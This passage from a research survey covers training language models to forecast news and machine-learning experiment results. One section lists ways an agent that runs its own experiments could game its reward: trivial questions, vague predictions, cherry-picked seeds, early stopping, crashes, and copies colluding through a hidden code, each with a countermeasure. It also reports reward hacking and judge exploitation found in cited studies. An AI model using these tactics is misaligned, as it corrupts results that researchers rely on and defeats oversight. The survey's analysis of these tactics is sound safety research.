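Most of the evidence that such rewards work comes from forecasting news events. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to match or surpass the accuracy of much larger models such as OpenAI's o1. Later projects have changed the source of the questions and what the forecaster can do before answering.

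*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from 248,321 news articles. One language model wrote about three questions per article, and another removed invalid questions and rewrote wording that leaked the answer. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. After filtering, 52,183 of the 744,963 candidates remained. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

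OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, writes a short answer and the probability that it is right. When trained with a Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Under the version of the score used, an honest forecaster whose best guess has probability *p* of being right expects a reward of *p*², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.01, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown". Adding a point for each correct answer raised the value of that guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its probability honestly.

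The final test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the training period. The questions came from news outlets that were not in the training data. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. Its confidence also became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science.

Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, also learns to look for evidence. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. For each of 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, the agent makes forecasts on several dates before the outcome, 3,965 in all. On each date it can search only the news published by then, and its reward is the negative of its Brier score, calculated once the outcome is known. All the events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised them.

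On 230 later events, training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds the squared errors for all the options, so spreading probability evenly over them would score 0.771. The much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 with the same tools. A version of AlphaBet trained on only one date per event scored 0.668.

The team then measured how much training had improved the agent's search and how much it had improved its forecasting. They gave the articles found by the trained and untrained agents to several models and asked them to forecast without searching further. The models' Brier scores were only 0.011 to 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles than with the untrained agent's. When both had the same articles, AlphaBet's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. This is encouraging for research questions,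 where the forecaster can work from a fixed set of records and mostly needs to weigh them well.

Better probabilities don't necessarily lead to better choices, though. A model that is too confident about everything can improve its Brier score by moving every forecast towards the average. This leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, and choosing between experiments depends mostly on that order. AlphaBet's gain in accuracy suggests it learned more than this kind of correction, but accuracy rose much less in some other projects. Chen and colleagues saw it rise by 1.3 points in both models they trained with RL. Their reward was 1 if the option with the highest stated probability came true, so stating 99% for that option earned the same reward as stating 51%.

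Gains from training can also be limited to the form of task used in training. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model improved on one benchmark but got worse on the other, where its score rose from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better). They suggest this is because the method trains on articles chosen in advance, and the trained agent searched less than the untrained one. Mantic's model gained seven points with a research summary and tools for building probability distributions, but only three without them.

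Luck in individual outcomes also makes the reward noisy. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of this noise with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage chance and showed the model only a random yes or no drawn with that chance. In one run the model learned nearly as well as from the true answers, but in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for formatting. For real events, Levy had more success using prediction-market prices than final outcomes. Experiments have no market price, but an operator can repeat them and score the forecast against the share of runs in which the intervention helped. The previous section's calculation favoured single runs for training because they provide more information per dollar. Levy's result is a reason to compare single and repeated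 runs in practice, though it comes from two runs of a very small model.

### When the forecaster can influence the answer

A model can exploit a badly designed grader even when it cannot influence the events it predicts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that RL alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the team first trained the model on examples of complete arguments. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* compared two ways of scoring predictions about simulated households. Agents trained with an automatic measure of text similarity completed 32.6% of their tasks. Agents trained with a language model as judge completed 3.6%, fewer than the 13.0% completed by the untrained agent, and the judge sometimes rewarded answers that merely exploited it. Research questions have an advantage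 here because a numerical gain can be scored without a judge.

The disadvantage of using experiments as prediction questions is that an AI researcher can control the event it is predicting. The proof that AlphaBet's reward favours honest forecasts assumes that the forecaster affects neither the questions nor their outcomes. This holds for news forecasters but not for an agent that proposes, predicts and runs its own experiments. The examples below are invented because forecasters in the news projects have no such control.

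An agent that chooses its own questions can game the reward most easily by picking trivial ones, such as whether multiplying the learning rate by a thousand ruins the run. An honest forecast of probability *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Rewarding improvement over a baseline forecaster removes most of the incentive to pick trivial questions. If the baseline forecast is 98% and the agent correctly forecasts 99%, the expected improvement is only 0.0001. If the baseline forecast is 50% and the agent correctly forecasts 70%, it is 0.04.

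The agent can still look for questions that the baseline predicts badly, such as those about a quirk in one environment's code. Updating the baseline regularly helps, but the agent may then spend its time finding the next quirk. A related problem, overestimation, arises when predictions replace real results and an agent favours whatever the forecaster overrates.

A stronger remedy is to have one model write the questions and another predict the answers, with neither rewarded more for easy questions. In Chen and colleagues' system, the question-writer concentrates on the kinds of question the forecaster has been getting wrong. For a weightlifting final, the original version produced a question about who would win, while the adapted one produced a question about the winner's total in kilograms. The forecaster's accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, but its confidence distinguished right answers from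 wrong ones as well as before, so the new questions were harder but not random. However, the question-writer is given only the wrong answers, so it would miss cases where the forecaster was right but overconfident.

Chen and colleagues also separate searching from predicting. One team of agents gathers evidence while the question is open, and RL then trains only the predictor, using the saved evidence. The predictor therefore can't earn a reward by finding an article that reveals the result. For experiments, the equivalent is to give the forecaster no computing power of its own, so it can't secretly run the experiment before predicting. The drawback is that the forecaster can't learn from running its own experiments, as good researchers do. Separation also fails if the models cooperate. For example, two copies of one model might come to share a code in which the wording of a question signals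 its answer.

An agent can also game the reward by making vague predictions. "This change makes training more stable" could be true of nearly any run if the agent decides afterwards what "stable" means. To prevent this, the operator can require the exact code, the measure and the number of training steps in advance, and have a program resolve the question. Chen and colleagues also compare drafts about the same event and outcome, and discard the whole group if their details conflict. Even when the wording is precise, the code may not match its description. For example, if the code switches the new activation function off after a hundred steps, a forecast of "no effect" will be correct but teach nothing about activation functions.

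An agent that runs the experiment can also adjust it until the result fits. If it forecast a gain of three minutes and measured five, it could change a setting, run the experiment again and call the first run a mistake. A subtler method is to change only the random seed and report the run that best matches the forecast. If the forecast is one standard deviation of the seed noise away from the mean result, a single run has about a 12% chance of landing within a quarter of a standard deviation of the forecast. With ten seeds, the chance that at least one run lands that close is about 72%.

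The operator should therefore record the forecast and freeze the code before the run. A separate system should choose new seeds, run the code several times and report every result. This stops the agent from picking favourable seeds, but if the code itself is dishonest, rerunning it will give the same misleading result. A second agent could write the code again from the description alone. Precisely described ideas usually give nearly the same result whichever model implements them, so a mismatch would be a good reason to inspect the code. However, a mismatch can also occur when an honest description leaves a choice open.

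An agent can game the reward by stopping a run early, when random fluctuations favor its prediction. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the gap between them moves one step up or down at random at each of ten checkpoints. The new system is ahead at the last checkpoint 38% of the time, but it is ahead at one or more checkpoints 75% of the time. An agent that predicts an improvement can therefore nearly double its success rate by stopping the run while the new system is ahead. Fixing the number of steps in advance and having a separate scheduler end the run prevents this.

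Running every experiment for a fixed length wastes compute when a run is plainly failing, and knowing when to give up is part of research judgment. The operator could let the agent stop runs early, but finish a random tenth of the stopped runs and give each of them ten times the weight in training. The rewards would then be correct on average but noisier. Deliberate crashes are harder to handle. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on live events, gives the lowest possible reward for any answer that isn't a valid probability. Doing the same for every crashed run would stop an agent from crashing an experiment to avoid a bad score, but it would also discourage the agent from trying ambitious changes that might crash by accident.

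## How well do current models predict cheap experiments?

Language models with no special training predict the results of small experiments much better than chance, but they still miss a lot that is predictable. Researchers have asked them to predict the new score, pick which of two programs will do better, or predict the rest of a training run from its start. These tests use different scales, which makes their results look further apart than they are.

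### Forecasting a score

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, a study led by the company Autolab AI, tests numerical predictions. Its experiments come from eight small Kaggle competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares in New York. For each competition, the team started with a program that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, then two changes to each of the four resulting programs. Each model therefore proposed 12 ideas per competition, for a total of 288. After the team removed failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 remained.

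Five models then forecast the score each idea would produce. They saw the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code change, but no other results. To pool results across competitions, the team divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the measured score changes in the same competition.

R² is the share of the variation in the predicted changes that a straight line accounts for when they are plotted against the measured changes. It is also the square of the ordinary correlation *r*, so it is 0 when predictions and results are unrelated and 1 when every point lies on the line.

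| Forecaster | R² | Slope of the line | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The baseline for the direction figures is about 74%, the accuracy someone could reach by knowing only whether the team had asked for an improvement or for a plausible change that would fail. When the team asked for improvements, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas, 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's raised the score. When it asked for changes that would fail, 15%, 15% and 27% still raised it. The forecasters didn't know which request had produced each idea, but Claude Opus 5.5 still did clearly better than 74%, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did slightly worse.

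The slope for Claude Opus 5.5 is 0.61, so ideas that changed the score by 2σ had an average forecast of about 1.2σ. All five slopes are below 1, and the study concludes that every model underestimates large changes. This is true of the changes that turned out to be large, but it doesn't show that the models are too cautious. Under squared error, the best forecast for an idea is the average gain of all the ideas that look the same to the forecaster. A forecaster that always gave this average couldn't know which ideas would turn out to be outliers, and its slope would equal its R². With an R² of 0.49, its slope would be 0.49, lower than Claude Opus 5.5's.

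Anyone using the forecasts needs the reverse slope, from predicted to measured change, which equals R² divided by the original slope. This gives about 0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3. When Claude Opus 5.5 forecasts a change of 1σ, the measured change therefore averages about 0.8σ. An agent that relies on the size of these forecasts should shrink them a little.

### What an R² of 0.49 is worth

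An R² of 0.49 sounds mediocre, but an agent that picks the top-ranked idea gets more than 49% of the available gain. Suppose predictions and gains follow bell curves with correlation *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Ideas with a prediction of *p* then have an average gain of *rp*. Let *m* be the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a bell curve. The top-ranked of *n* ideas has an average prediction of *m*, and the best of *n* ideas has an average gain of *m*, so

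$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{gain of the top-ranked idea}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{gain of the best idea}]} = \frac{r\,m}{m} = r = \sqrt{R^2}$$

By this formula, Claude Opus 5.5 captures about 70% of the best idea's gain, and Kimi K3 captures 36% despite its R² of 0.13. The share stays the same however many ideas there are, but the regret grows with the number of ideas. With ten ideas, the best is 1.54 standard deviations above average and Claude Opus 5.5's choice is 1.08 above, a regret of 0.46. With a hundred ideas, the figures are 2.51 and 1.76, a regret of 0.75. The larger pool still yields a better chosen idea.

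The 70% figure is probably too high for an agent that ranks its own proposals. Half of the ideas in the study were attempts to make things worse, so their results probably vary more than those of sincere proposals would, which makes them easier to rank. If the variance of the gains halved while the forecaster's errors stayed the same, its R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.32 and the captured share from 70% to 57%.

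The bell curve is also only a rough fit. If it fit exactly, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.70 would get the direction right about 75% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 got it right 82% of the time. A few very large misses could explain this, because they lower R² a lot but hardly affect how often the direction is right.

### How much is left to predict

The Autolab team ran each idea only once, so nobody knows what R² a perfect forecaster would have reached. *TasteVal* estimates this limit. In each of its eight tasks, a model or a human expert designs the experiments, and the same coding agent carries them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

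For the prediction test, the team took 1,173 experiments from 120 of these research runs, on four of the tasks. The forecaster reads the task, a description of the next experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores. It then predicts the next validation score. If the prediction is *ŷ*, the result is *y*, and *d* is the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, the error is

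$$\text{scaled error} = \min\left(2,\ \frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{d}\right)$$

Suppose a run's losses so far are 3.50, 3.44 and 3.46. The changes are 0.06 and 0.02, so *d* is 0.04. If the forecast for the next experiment is 3.43 and it ends at 3.41, the forecast is off by 0.02, and the scaled error is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Scaled errors are capped at 2 so that one disastrous experiment doesn't dominate the average.

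Predicting that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting a return to the run's best score so far gives 0.561. The team estimated a noise floor of 0.211 from the 24 experiments it repeated. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and the noise floor, which puts the best error near 0.41. They have closed about 43% of the gap from the harder baseline of 0.561.

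Models may be closer to the limit than this suggests. The reruns used new training seeds but reused the coding agent's code, and two correct implementations of the same description can score differently. The team therefore calls 0.211 a lower bound. If the true floor were 0.30, models would have closed 64% of the gap.

The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. The team extended a fitted S-shaped curve and estimates that 90% of the gap will be closed in October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The estimate extrapolates over four years from four tasks. The team set the curve to level off at the noise floor, so it was bound to close the gap eventually, and the interval doesn't allow for progress that follows a different shape.

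*TasteVal* reports prediction scores only for models, so it can't show whether the experts would have predicted better. But Claude Opus 5.5 did research more efficiently than the experts, which suggests that a model can do good research even when its predictions are far from perfect.

### Choosing between two programs

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices with 895 working programs that AI agents had written for 26 competition tasks, which gave 18,438 pairs. For each pair, the forecaster reads the task, both programs and a written report on the data, then picks the program it predicts will score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for always picking the more complex program.

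Running both programs doesn't always identify the better one either, so these accuracies are better than they look. When Zheng and colleagues ran both programs, the one with the higher validation score did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 thus gained, from a few seconds of reading, about half the advantage over guessing that hours of computing would have given.

The team also asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank longer lists. Its first choice was the best program in 61.3% of pairs and 31.1% of lists of five. The team describes this drop as a failure to scale, but the success rate from guessing also falls, from 50% to 20%, so the model's advantage over guessing was about 11 percentage points in both cases. The rank correlation was between 0.22 and 0.25 at every list length.

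Zheng and colleagues then built ForeAgent by modifying an existing agent called AIDE. At each improvement step, ForeAgent writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and runs only the winner. The threshold is useful because the model was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. On five scientific tasks, ForeAgent reached its best performance in about a sixth of AIDE's time and explored 3.2 times as many programs. Its final results were 6% better on average, measured by the share of human contestants it beat. With three runs per task, luck could account for much of that 6%. On one task ForeAgent did slightly worse than AIDE, and on another both agents beat every human contestant.

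Newer models do somewhat better when they can also see what the agent has already tried. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested models on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier agent runs, and showed them previous programs with their scores. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better program 64.7% to 67.4% of the time. Another model that read all three models' reasoning before deciding reached 69.4%. The team used pairs because it had found forecasts of absolute scores unreliable, but the Autolab results suggest that the strongest models can now make useful ones.

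*Language Models as AI Research World Models* reports rank correlations instead. Without past results, Claude Opus 5's predicted rankings of interventions had correlations of 0.43 to 0.62 with the actual rankings across five research environments. Providing past results raises these correlations considerably. In one environment, the correlations for 13 models without past results ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, so at least one model's ranking was worse than random.

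The bell-curve model can put all of these results on one scale. If a forecaster picks the better of two candidates with probability *A*, or has a Spearman correlation of *ρ*, then

$$r = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

and *r* is again the share of the best gain that the top-ranked candidate captures.

| Study | Forecaster | Reported result | Implied share of best gain |
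|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* | Claude Opus 5.5 | R² of 0.49 | 70% |
| *Language Models as AI Research World Models* | Claude Opus 5 | Spearman 0.43 to 0.62 | 45% to 64% |
| Foster and colleagues | Three frontier models | 64.7% to 67.4% of pairs | 44% to 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% of pairs | 35% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 58.8% of pairs | 27% |

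The conversion is rough, and the pools of experiments are very different. Both studies that used pairs also dropped the pairs that were too close to call, which raises the measured accuracy. Still, the table suggests that strong models capture about half of the available gain and the newest captures more. Part of Claude Opus 5.5's lead probably comes from the deliberately bad ideas in its pool.

### Predicting the rest of a run

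Forecasting is easier once a run has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models the first 20% of the curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and the code, and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66. A curve-fitting program given no information about the experiments beyond the start of each curve scored 0.62, so most of that skill is possible without understanding research.

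The difference between language models and curve-fitting methods is clearer on noisy reward curves from RL. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on these curves, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. Claude Opus 5's score fell to 0.31 on runs by members of the public, which had sparse logs. No method reliably identified runs that were about to fail.

One of the team's tests comes closer to research judgment. The team trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the model after the visible part of the curve. After reading a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time. However, all 36 pairs test the same code change with different settings and seeds, so the result is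 closer to one correct prediction than to 36. More impressively, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

### What makes an experiment hard to predict

The same model can predict results very well in one competition and poorly in another. In the Autolab study, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comment classification but 0.39 for dog breed identification. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on leaf classification. The best model did worst on the two image tasks, identifying dog breeds and cleaning up scanned documents.

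The evidence is too weak to conclude that images are the problem. Each competition has only about 34 ideas, so an R² of 0.39 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.63. The document-cleaning task also appears in the test by Zheng and colleagues, where it was one of DeepSeek-V3.2's best tasks. The model was right on 76% of pairs, while GPT-5.1 was right on only 54% of the same pairs. Across all the image tasks in that test, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for language tasks and 57% for other data.

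Two examples show why some results are harder to predict than others. One idea for a competition about requests for free pizza was to tell the program whether the giver's username was known. A forecaster can work out that this would help, because a known giver more or less means that the request succeeded. The score rose by 2.75σ. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast a rise of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 forecast a fall. In the dog-breed competition, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in the penalty on large weights, expecting it to hurt. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed and forecast a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ. The right strength for a penalty depends on details of the data that hardly anyone could work out by reading the code.

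Effects close to the noise are also hard to predict. All five Autolab forecasters got the direction right more often when changes smaller than 0.25σ were excluded. Models that design experiments also tend to neglect this noise. *TasteVal* reports that the strongest human experts measured the variation between repeated runs at the start and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

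If an idea is vague, the forecaster has to guess how the programmer will implement it, and even a precise idea can be coded badly. In the Autolab study, one coding model set its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial prediction, so the score did not measure whether the idea was good. A forecaster that sees the final code might notice such a limit.

### What helps

Reading the code seems to help strong models. When Autolab removed the code change from the prompt and left only the description, R² fell for the three strongest forecasters and barely changed for the other two. A description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Claude Opus 5.5. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

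Zheng and colleagues found a larger benefit from information about the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 56.7% of the time with only the task and code, 59.0% with statistics about the data added, and 61.3% with a written interpretation of those statistics added too. With a report on the wrong data, accuracy was 56.8%, so the improvement came from the report's content and not just from a longer prompt.

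More reasoning also helps, though some models gain little. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 55.9% of the time when it answered at once and 61.3% when it reasoned first. In the Autolab study, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. By the square-root rule, the captured share rose from 59% to 70%. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 gained almost nothing. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Claude Opus 5's rank correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. Size alone seems to matter less. Among the Qwen models Zheng and colleagues tried, accuracy levelled off at about 30 billion parameters and stayed flat up to a trillion.

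Tools improve predictions surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues let models work on the training-curve questions as agents, with Python and, in some trials, literature search. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed the skill score by at most 0.11.

A short trial run helps much more. When Foster and colleagues let an agent spend five minutes testing simplified versions of the candidates, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Most of the benefit comes in the first five minutes, so a forecaster that can run even a tiny experiment should usually do so before deciding on a large one.

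## Can the skill be learned from records of past experiments?

The models in the previous section had no special preparation for forecasting experiments. A developer can prepare a model by training it on records of past experiments or by putting the records in its prompt. Training changes the model's parameters, so the model keeps what it learns, while prompting leaves them unchanged, so the developer has to include the records with every question. Both methods improve predictions, but how much they help depends on how closely the new question resembles the records.

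A question can go beyond the records in three ways. It can be about a new intervention in an environment the records cover, such as an untried activation function in the 124-million-parameter model. It can be about a new environment, with a different model family, data set or starting recipe. Or it can be about a new scale, with a run much larger than any in the records. A larger run is also a new environment, but scale needs separate treatment because very large runs cost too much for anyone to collect many records of them.

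### Published comparisons

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) extracted pairs of competing ideas and their benchmark results from conference papers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 pairs. Given a research goal and descriptions of two ideas without their results, the model picks the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. With the same tool for searching older papers, the model's accuracy was 51.9% before fine-tuning and 77.0% after.

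The model compares each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the right one both times. A model that guesses separately each time scores 25% on average, while one that guesses once and repeats its choice scores 50%. A weak model can therefore double its score just by learning to ignore the order.

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5-turbo much less, from 45.0% to 53.7%. This suggests that the 6,000 examples partly taught GPT-4.1 to use knowledge of machine learning it already had. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first left its accuracy at about 48%.

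Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five researchers per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system on 29. Using only the best researcher on each topic, picked after the answers were known, would have gotten 27 right. The system probably does better than a typical panel, but 45 pairs are too few to show that it beats a good expert.

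A smaller model can learn the task too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 10,619 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. The trained model scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs, compared with 20–25% before training. GPT-5 scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The test ideas were new to the model, but they came from the same leaderboards as the training pairs.

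Papers usually report that their own new method wins, so a model could do well by picking the newer or more elaborate idea. Both teams tested for such shortcuts. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas reduced it only a little. The system slightly preferred longer descriptions. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible cues, such as heavier use of mathematics, and kept 289 that were neither very common nor very rare among the winners. The system was right 81.3% of the time when a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. Shallow cues may therefore account for some of its accuracy, but not most of it.

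The 8-billion-parameter model also did about as well when the winning idea was reworded, and for more than 85% of pairs it picked the same idea whichever order the two were shown in. However, most versions of the model favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the largest performance gaps. One version, trained with RL, sometimes explained its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The team argues that recent ideas often are stronger, which is a fair defence of the forecasts, but recency can't help an agent choose between two ideas that it wrote at about the same time.

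The test closest to that situation used 33 pairs from an unpublished project, each comparing a new prompting method with its baseline. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result is encouraging but compatible with guessing.

### New interventions in a familiar environment

Logged experiments include the failures that papers leave out. Of the 497,056 programs that *MLE-World* used for training, 52% crashed and 7% ran out of time. The forecaster is a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. Its input *x* is the program, the list of installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. Its target *y* is the recorded result. Training adjusts the parameters *φ* to minimise

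$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the log score from the section on rewards, with its sign reversed and applied to the whole text of the result. The training favours honest probabilities even without RL. The probability that the model gives to its predicted type of error measures its confidence. On the 1,700 test programs, predictions with higher confidence were right more often.

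The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the trained model, the best prompted model, and three methods that only look up old results. A predicted validation score counts as correct if it is within 5% of the real one.

| Forecaster | Printed output | Type of error, if any | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLE-World* | 77.9 | 86.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1 | 57.2 | 18.6 |
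| Copy the most similar program's result | 28.0 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Copy the parent program's result | 22.3 | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| Give the task's typical result | – | 34.2 | 55.2 |

For validation scores, much of the model's lead over DeepSeek comes from training on the same 17 tasks, while DeepSeek saw no earlier results. Always guessing the typical score for the task would have raised accuracy from DeepSeek's 18.6% to 55.2%. The remaining 23 points of the lead are better evidence that the model learned how a program's code affects its score. The evidence is stronger for the printed output, where copying the output of the most similar program was right only 28% of the time, because a one-line difference can cause a completely different error.

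A forecast within 5% of the actual score can still be useless for choosing between good programs. If every decent program for a task scores between 0.94 and 0.98, forecasting 0.96 for each of them is always correct by this standard but doesn't help distinguish the better ones.

The trained model also uses 13 to 1,061 times less GPU time than the prompted models. Its typical answer is 160 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with about 12,000 for DeepSeek, which reasons at length before answering. An agent could therefore use it to check every candidate program, and a developer could use such predictions as rewards when training other agents.

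*Language Models as AI Research World Models* tested forecasting from past records without training the forecasting model. The team collected 2,653 records from nine research environments, using 171,862 hours on H100 GPUs. That is about 65 hours per record, or $194 at $3 an hour, so many of these experiments are cheap only by comparison with frontier runs. The team put some of the records in Claude Opus 5's prompt and asked it to forecast the gains from other interventions in the same environment. The table shows the Spearman correlations between predicted and measured gains. The last column is for a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar interventions in the same records and predicts their median gain.

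| Environment | Records in prompt | No records | With records | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100 million parameters | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| RL for coding, 7 billion parameters | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
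| Average | | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

On the bell-curve scale from the previous section, the rise from 0.51 to 0.77 means the top-ranked idea would capture about 79% of the best available gain, up from about 52%. The nearest-neighbour method did better than Claude Opus 5 did without records in four of the five environments, so looking up similar experiments already helps a good deal. With records, Claude Opus 5 did better than the nearest-neighbour method in all five.

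Having the records matters more than the choice of model. In the 100-million-parameter environment, the weakest of the 13 models reached a correlation of 0.64 when given records, slightly above the strongest model's 0.62 without them. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.89 with records at its lowest reasoning setting, but only 0.65 without them at its best setting.

Forecasts of the size of a gain improved too, though less evenly. In the mathematics environment, the average error fell from 1.58 percentage points to 0.91. Scores from repeated runs of the starting system had a standard deviation of 0.59 points. If the interventions are equally noisy and the noise follows a bell curve, a perfect forecaster would have an average error of 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47. Learning from the records therefore removed about 60% of the avoidable error. The same calculation gives only 36% for the 100-million-parameter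 environment, where the ranking was almost perfect, so a forecaster can evidently learn to rank changes long before it learns to predict the size of their gains.

The largest improvement came in the environment where the goal is to make a finished model run faster. The average error there fell from 13.2 tokens per second to 1.3, while the nearest-neighbour method's error stayed at 13.2. The scoring rule assigns a speed of zero to any configuration that damages the model's predictions too much. Claude Opus 5 probably used the records to work out which configurations would score zero, and so avoided a few very large errors.

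The model saw the records only in its prompt, so these results show that a strong model can use experimental experience, but not that training has given it lasting research judgment. Keeping the records in the prompt lets a laboratory add a new one minutes after a run finishes and switch to a better model without retraining. But the whole collection has to fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), which was a million tokens here. Half a million programs of the kind in *MLE-World* would need well over a thousand times that. The team next plans to train models on records and compare them with prompted ones.

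### New environments

A very simple forecaster can score well in a familiar environment. Zhao and colleagues tested one on their training curves. It reads the first fifth of a run, finds the five past runs with the most similar starts, and averages how they continued. Many of the past runs belong to sweeps, which are groups of runs that differ only in a few settings such as the learning rate. The forecaster scored 0.85 on the skill scale from the previous section when the past runs included others from the same sweep, 0.57 without that sweep, and 0.38 without any runs from the same source. Its apparent skill had come mostly from interpolating between near-identical runs. The best curve-fitting program, which uses none of these past runs, scored 0.62.

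To train their own forecasters, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 and 9 billion parameters on records of up to 8,727 public training runs, leaving out every sweep that appears in the test. Before this training, the larger model scored 0.38 on pretraining runs and 0.47 on fine-tuning runs. Afterwards it scored 0.73 and 0.71, about level with the best general-purpose models, which scored 0.70 and 0.65. The smaller model came close with fewer than a thousand runs and about an hour of training on one GPU. Some indirect links between training and test runs remained, but removing the 22 most directly related records changed the smaller model's scores by at most 0.022.

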